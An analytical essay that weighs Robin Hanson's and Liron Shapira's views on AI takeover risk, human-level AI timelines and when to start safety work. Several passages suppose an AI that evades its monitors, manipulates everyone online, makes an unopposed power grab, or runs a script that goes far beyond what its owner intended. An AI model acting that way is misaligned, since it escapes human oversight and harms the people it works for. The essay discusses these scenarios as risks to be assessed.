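Shapira's figure had risen to about 50%, and Hanson's was still below 1%, by the time the two debated in *Robin Hanson vs. Liron Shapira*, a Doom Debates episode released on 8 July 2024. The numbers don't measure quite the same thing, because Hanson's is mainly about a sudden takeover and Shapira's, his P(doom), also covers slower routes to disaster.

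Shapira explains human success by optimization power, his term for a system's ability to steer the world toward a chosen outcome across many domains. He ranked natural selection, human brains and AI as top-level optimizers, and placed culture one level down, with writing and science, among the things that help an optimizer work better. Hanson disagreed. Humans had big brains for half a million years, he said, so brains can't explain the recent take-off. He credits culture, by which he means the ability to watch what others do, work out which parts are worth copying, and copy them. Culture let people accumulate innovations far faster than genes could. Growth depends on both inventing things and spreading them, and Hanson thinks the spreading usually matters more.

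Hanson should have told Hanania that if people surpassed chimpanzees because many minds could pool what they had learned, one brilliant mind working alone has no obvious way to repeat that.

Shapira asked whether an ape could become a scientist if it grew up in a virtual-reality headset that perfectly simulated an enlightened ape culture. Hanson said no, because apes can't absorb culture, but that apes who could absorb it would have been able to do science. He wasn't sure that humans had needed such large brains. Shapira asked why, then, evolution had kept enlarging the human head until childbirth became dangerous. Larger brains seem to have kept bringing large benefits until they no longer fitted through the pelvis, and computers don't have that problem. Hanson agreed that bigger brains were valuable, perhaps for outwitting other people, but he didn't see size as one of the more promising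 ways to improve a human.

Shapira also asked whether Hanson's method, applied at the dawn of humanity, would have predicted what humans became. Hanson thought an observer might have seen early culture improving and expected growth to accelerate, though probably not in such sharp steps. He readily admitted to a lot of uncertainty about AI, but he didn't accept that uncertainty alone justifies a 50% chance of everyone dying within a generation.

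When Shapira described how things might go wrong, Hanson's replies relied on there being many AIs. In one of Shapira's scenarios, a business asks "GPT-10" how to make more money and runs the script it supplies, which does far more than the owner meant. Hanson compared this to taking bad advice from a consultant, in a world where everybody else has AIs to protect them. Shapira also said that a system much smarter than humanity could manipulate everyone on the internet at once. Hanson replied that it could if it were the only one, but not if there were billions at similar levels.

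### What Shapira added afterwards

Shapira then spent five hours reviewing the recording and published the main exchanges, along with new arguments, in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024). Hanson had no chance to answer the new arguments in the debate, and some are better than those Shapira made at the time.

The best objection uses Hanson's own theory that spreading innovations matters more than inventing them. Shapira imagines a single AI with more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity, in which one part can pass a discovery to another in under a millisecond. If copying is the human superpower, software has more of it than humans do, because it can copy what it has learned exactly and any number of times. Hanson could fairly answer that a discovery so easy to copy within one company's system is also easy for rivals to steal or imitate. How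 far the leading company can get ahead then depends on how well it keeps its secrets, which neither man discussed in any depth.

Shapira's chess example is less damaging to Hanson's argument. In 1970, he writes, you could have said that people play chess well because of culture, since they learn from books and from each other. Then AlphaZero learned to play well from the rules alone, by playing against itself. But most useful knowledge doesn't come with a set of rules, as chess does. Hanson had already told Hanania that AI does best at games, because their rules generate as much data as anyone could want.

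Shapira has the stronger argument about corporations. Hanson had argued in the debate that firms are much better than us at marketing and constantly try to trick us, but that competition keeps them tolerable. Shapira answers in his analysis that firms are only mildly superintelligent, since they have to think with human employees. By superintelligence he means something that can copy itself a billion times, with every copy better than the best human at everything. Walmart is evidence that rivals can restrain a powerful organisation made of people, but it is very little evidence that they could restrain a superintelligence of this kind.

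They also disagreed about how to combine the risks. Hanson said that foom requires many things to happen, each fairly unlikely. Shapira later listed seven and calculated that if each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. During the debate, he called this kind of argument a trick, because you can make almost any prediction look unlikely by cutting it into enough pieces. Hanson told him to name an underlying event that would make the pieces happen together. Shapira answered afterwards that an AI that had improved by orders of magnitude and didn't share human values would probably have got past its monitors too.

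If the rapid improvement and the changed values each have a 50% chance, as before, but each of the other five steps has an 80% chance once both have happened, the total is about 8%, ten times the earlier figure. To reach 50% by this route alone, you would need about 90% at every step. Shapira's reasoning applies least to the last item on the list, that no other AI notices the power grab and opposes it, because whatever made one AI so capable may well have made its rivals capable too.

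### Could AI speed up AI research?

In the debate, Shapira pointed out that once engineers set out to beat animals at transport, they soon did so by a huge margin. Hanson replied that faster transport doesn't make it much easier to invent still faster transport. AI could be different, since an AI might itself do AI research. On Bankless, Hanson had said that people had tried to get AI systems to improve themselves, but that it usually didn't work very well. He said people usually improve them by other means, such as more data, more hardware or a new algorithm.

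Even if AI turned out to be very good at this work, Hanson could still be right about takeover. He told Hanania that people already use code to improve code whenever they can. He denies that one project could get so far ahead this way that nobody else's AIs could hold it back. On Bankless, he pointed out that a method wouldn't make one system stand out if it improved that system only as fast as the others were already improving. To test his view, you would want to know whether the leading lab's advantage over its rivals is growing, which a speed-up across the whole field wouldn't show.

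Shapira wrote after the debate that a rise in AI's intelligence over years or decades would be fast enough to lead to the outcome he fears, unless people could align the AIs and catch up with them in intelligence. Steady progress by many labs at once could also lead to that outcome, without any one lab breaking away.

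## When does he expect human-level AI, and why would he wait to work on its risks?

In September 2019, Hanson told Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. Steady progress by many labs would be much less worrying if it took centuries to get there. In the July 2024 debate with Shapira, he estimated about a hundred years.

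His latest forecast is in the Info-Tech interview, which was online by 11 August 2026. He didn't give a year, but said the present AI boom probably wouldn't produce machines that can replace people at everything, and that another boom in about 30 years might. That sounds much sooner than a century, but he mentioned it only as a possibility, so he may not have changed his mind. His blog posts from that September and October are mostly about culture and morality, and none has a new date for AI in its title.

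### Jobs and booms

Hanson gets his dates from the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases went, without a detailed model of the case at hand. He doesn't think asking the experts is enough. AI researchers surveyed about how long human-level AI will take tend to say 40 or 50 years. But as he recalled to AI Impacts, one survey also asked when most people would lose their jobs, and the times they gave were about twice as long. If computers could do everything more cheaply, employers would use them, so the two answers ought to be close.

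He explains the gap with construal-level theory, an idea from psychology. People think about distant, abstract things with simple theories and too much confidence, and they notice the messy details only up close. For example, you may feel sure that you will someday have a happy marriage, but much less sure that you will get through next week with the person you are seeing.

Hanson would rather ask someone who has spent 20 years on one part of AI how far that part has come. If the answer were, say, a tenth of the way, the rest would take another 180 years at the same rate. Long reminded Hanson that a similar calculation in 2012 had given him an estimate of at least a century. The method works only if researchers know roughly how much work remains and the pace doesn't change. Hanson himself said that past experience stops being relevant if the tools, people and incentives change, and all three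 have changed a great deal since 2019.

He also wanted people to track how automated jobs are, so that they could spot a break in the trend if AI began to change things. A database called O*NET divides American work into about 800 kinds of job, and over 20 years people had rated how automated each one was, on a scale from one to five. Hanson found that 25 fairly mundane features of a job predicted about half the variation in these ratings, and that this relationship had hardly changed in 20 years. When a job became more automated, this had almost no effect on its wages or number of workers. He pointed out that most of this automation had nothing to do with AI.

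Shapira thinks jobs are the wrong thing to watch, because AI's capabilities rise before it takes jobs. He looks at how many domains AI has entered and how well it does in each. By 2024, self-driving cars had put few drivers out of work, but they could already get around the San Francisco Bay Area, and Shapira recalled that they were about ten times safer than human drivers. He is right that capability can rise without showing up in employment figures, which reflect only the jobs employers have already handed over. AI reaches human level when it is *able* to do nearly all jobs, even if people still hold them.

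Hanson prefers jobs as a measure of AI progress partly because impressive demonstrations have misled people before. He told AI Impacts about booms in the 1930s, in the 1960s and 70s, and in the 1990s. Each time, people saw a machine do something new, and some concluded that machines would soon do everything. In the 1960s, they thought a machine that could play chess must be smart enough to do everything else. The Future of Life Institute asked him in November 2022 whether the current boom was different, in an interview largely about which measures of AI progress are worth following. When Geoff Nielson asked much the same in 2026, Hanson said that "every time is different", so pointing to differences doesn't help much.

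But a few failed booms are weaker evidence than they sound. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives the next attempt a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. With three earlier booms, that is one in five. By this crude estimate, someone who knew only about the booms should bet against this one but still take it very seriously. Hanson partly agrees. He told Info-Tech that any boom could be the last, and that people should set up insurance as soon as possible against robots taking their jobs.

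### How lumpy is progress?

Even someone who expects a long wait might worry that human-level AI will arrive early. Hanson thinks the chance of that depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. He gave AI Impacts the example of a technology that is 200 years away on average. If it needs a single discovery, which could come in any year, it has a 0.5% chance of arriving each year, which is high enough to justify starting work now.

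If human-level AI needs many discoveries, one after another, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Suppose there are *n* equal steps, each taking 200/*n* years on average, with the same chance of being finished in each year it is worked on. The standard deviation, or how far the actual date is likely to be from the average, is then 200/√*n* years.

| Steps needed | Standard deviation | Chance of arriving within 20 years |
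|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | about 10% |
| 2 | 141 years | about 2% |
| 4 | 100 years | less than 0.1% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

Hanson said that if progress isn't lumpy, the technology might take 10% more or less time than expected, which matches the bottom row.

His favourite evidence is how often researchers cite each other's papers. Most papers get few citations, and the handful with the most account for a fairly small share of the total. The pattern is about the same in every field, including mathematics. That may be a reason to distrust the measure, because mathematics does seem to have a few results that almost everything else relies on. If citation counts don't reflect that, they might not reflect a big step in AI either. Hanson allowed that fields might differ in some deeper way that citations don't show.

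He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, was a sudden advance of sorts. But he thought it was no bigger than others in 70 years of computing, and he remembered a blog post showing that it was on trend after accounting for the computing power it used.

Bergal also brought up computing power. Some people forecast AI by estimating how much computation it needs and when that much will be affordable, which tends to give earlier dates. Hanson replied that computers had long since passed the cockroach in computing power, yet nobody could build a machine that did everything a cockroach does. Long asked whether a simulation of some of the things bees do would count. "That's cute, but it's not doing the bee," Hanson said, adding that he'd want to see it survive in a hive with its parasites.

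Hanson compares the brain to a program with 100,000 lines of code that spends 90% of its time running 100 of them. If you understood those 100 lines, you would understand most of what the brain is doing at any moment but still miss nearly everything that makes it work. He conceded that things would look different if the machine-learning systems of the day could do basically everything once they were big enough and had enough data. AI companies have since been trying more or less that. Nobody has replicated the bee, but one large model can now write software, translate and answer questions about quantum physics, which is much more than you would expect from Hanson's picture of many separate tools.

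He also described an experiment that could change his mind. Researchers would build systems with different architectures, or overall designs, and put varying amounts of work into each. He'd be unmoved if a better architecture made a system only 10% better, but if it made the system 100 times better, one team could leap ahead.

A bigger problem with using lumpiness to defend a late date is that smooth progress makes the date more predictable, but not later. Hanson could be completely right about lumpiness and still be wrong about the date by a century. If human-level AI were 20 years away on average and needed 100 equal steps, the standard deviation would be two years, so it would almost certainly arrive in 16 to 24 years.

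Recent evidence suggests the same. MIT FutureTech's *HyperAI* (2026) describes a study of thousands of real work tasks across the American economy, led by Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson. They found AI improving quickly but without sudden surges. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) contrasts this with work by METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. That work found models going from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. Even the surges METR found are slow compared with foom. Neither finding gives much support to a wait of a hundred years.

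### The case for waiting

Hanson doesn't think people should ignore AI risk. He told AI Impacts that AI will be a huge part of the world and will deserve plenty of effort at some point. But he thinks it's better to wait until most problems appear in a substantial form, because people will know more by then and have more to spend. At a hypothetical return of 5% a year, for example, $100 becomes about $1,150 in 50 years.

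This is close to the old question of whether it is better to give to charity now, when you're older, or after your death. Hanson discussed that question with Wiblin and Harris in a 2018 interview, along with whether anyone can predict when new technologies will arrive. His years at Xanadu had persuaded him that foresight is possible but badly rewarded, which may be why there is so little of it.

In August 2020 Dwarkesh Patel put a harder version of the question to him. Hanson had written that nobody important seems to be working for the very long term, and Patel suggested the obvious reason that the future is too unpredictable for such work to achieve anything. According to a machine-made summary of the episode, Hanson answered that no organisation has managed to gather resources and keep passing them on to itself, because the individuals in it have other interests. Saving money does get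 around some of Patel's objection, since whoever spends it will know much more than whoever saved it. But the money can't easily make up for lost time. If a piece of safety research takes 20 years because each result depends on the one before, ten times the budget won't get it done in two.

Bergal also said that even if AI is far off, people could start training researchers now, and that some of today's problems will probably come up again later. Hanson asked her to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to build a field to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought people should build a field shortly before they need it. His comparison is fair if AI is centuries away, but someone who can't tell whether it is that far off or much closer would be wise to train a few researchers now.

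Hanson also doubts that worrying in the abstract is much use. When engineers study failures that never happen, such as a pipe bursting in a nuclear plant just as something else breaks, they work from the plans for a particular plant. Most things also go wrong on a small scale first. Car crashes are frequent and local, so people could wait for crashes before deciding what to do about them. Hanson doesn't expect foom, but he accepts that it would be an exception, because people could only act before anything had visibly gone wrong.

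Hanson thought a few people should always be checking whether the time has come to work on AI risk. A dozen could be fine, he thought, and a hundred would probably be enough. He minded more that AI risk took up so much of the attention of people who think seriously about the future at all. He'd like to see a book with 20 chapters on different futures, only one of them about AI.

Hanson also worried that if people warned about AI too early, later warnings would be ignored. He gave the example of space enthusiasts, who have said for 50 years that now is the time to colonise space. People have learned to ignore them, and may also ignore whoever turns out to be right. Long answered that most AI safety researchers claim only a small chance of something very important. Hanson thought that would be fine if there were only 100 experts, but there were also 100,000 fans, and the experts couldn't control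 what the fans said.

The most revealing exchange came late in the interview. Bergal said that if AI were only 20 years away, and looked roughly like the systems of 2019, people could do useful work on it already. They could study what goes on inside neural networks, for example, or use trusted AIs to check slightly smarter ones. Hanson said he had no objection to any of this *if* you accepted the 20 years. So his case for waiting depends almost entirely on his forecast. (He returned to the subject in a June 2022 blog post called "Why Not Wait?", which Hanania includes in a reading list.)

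### The forecast in late 2026

Hanson gave Info-Tech a forecast that people will be able to check. He expects software spending to triple over about ten years, with 20% of the new total going to AI companies and making up about half their revenue. For example, if software spending is $1 trillion a year now (an invented round number), it would rise to $3 trillion, and AI companies would get $600 billion of that and earn $1.2 trillion overall. He said the effect would be on the scale of the internet or a bit bigger, which is about what the economy needs to keep growing as it has. Under this forecast, most people's jobs would be safe.

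In Stanford GSB (2026), the economist Charles Jones described a similar business-as-usual future, in which AI keeps growth steady until the next big invention. He also thinks most jobs, though not software engineering, have parts that are very hard to automate. But he still worries about superintelligence, saying "maybe it doesn't end well."

Others have moved much further from Hanson's view. In *What the hell happened with AI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and two months later said he had never felt so far behind. Wiblin, who had interviewed Hanson eight years earlier, asks the same question as Hanson, whether this is just another cycle of hype. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work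 jobs by 2027, and 50% by 2034. His forecast covers only knowledge work, but it is still very far from Hanson's.

METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Alexander says METR's graph and some other evidence suggest that time horizons are growing exponentially, fast enough to cross human level near the early end of his range. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where Hanson expects AI to do well, so this growth fits what he said in 2026. It's much harder to reconcile with his 2019 claim that people knew enough to tell that AI wasn't close.

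Employment figures could change little in the meantime. Suppose, as an invented example, that the number of call centre workers peaked at the end of 2023 and has since fallen by 2% of that peak each year, as AI chatbots spread. If you extend the fall in a straight line, call centres will employ people until the 2070s. Hanson's method works roughly this way, and its weakness is that when a change has only just begun, a straight line can easily give a date that is decades too late.

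In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even when AI methods improve quickly, people and organisations take much longer to change how they work, so the effects on the economy will build up over decades. This supports Hanson's view that most people will keep their jobs for a good while, but it weakens his case for using employment figures to decide when to work on the risks. If organisations are holding AI back, machines could be able to do nearly every job years before those figures show it, and anyone waiting for them would start too late.

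### Have the concrete problems arrived?

Hanson told Info-Tech that regulation works best when something concrete has gone wrong repeatedly, as with drugs that killed people. He didn't think AI had reached that point, saying "not much is going wrong at all". He gave nuclear power as an example of acting too early, because he thinks fear kept a very promising technology from achieving much.

After that interview, in September 2026, the economist Daron Acemoglu published an article about AI security breaches. He thinks the way companies train their models may have produced a "distorted intelligence", which may explain the breaches. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes him calling it "obvious" that current models do things that conflict with human objectives.

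Security breaches are the sort of concrete problem Hanson had in mind. They happen in particular systems, and people can count them and investigate their causes. Even someone who doesn't believe in foom, or in human-level AI this century, can want somebody to prevent them.

Hanson could reply that the breaches were small crashes of the kind he predicted, and that people noticed them in time to learn from them. That seems right, and it supports his view that trouble usually shows up early. But it also means that his reason for waiting no longer applies, at least to this kind of trouble. And people can learn from a breach quickly only if some of them already know how to investigate one, which is roughly what Bergal meant by building a field.
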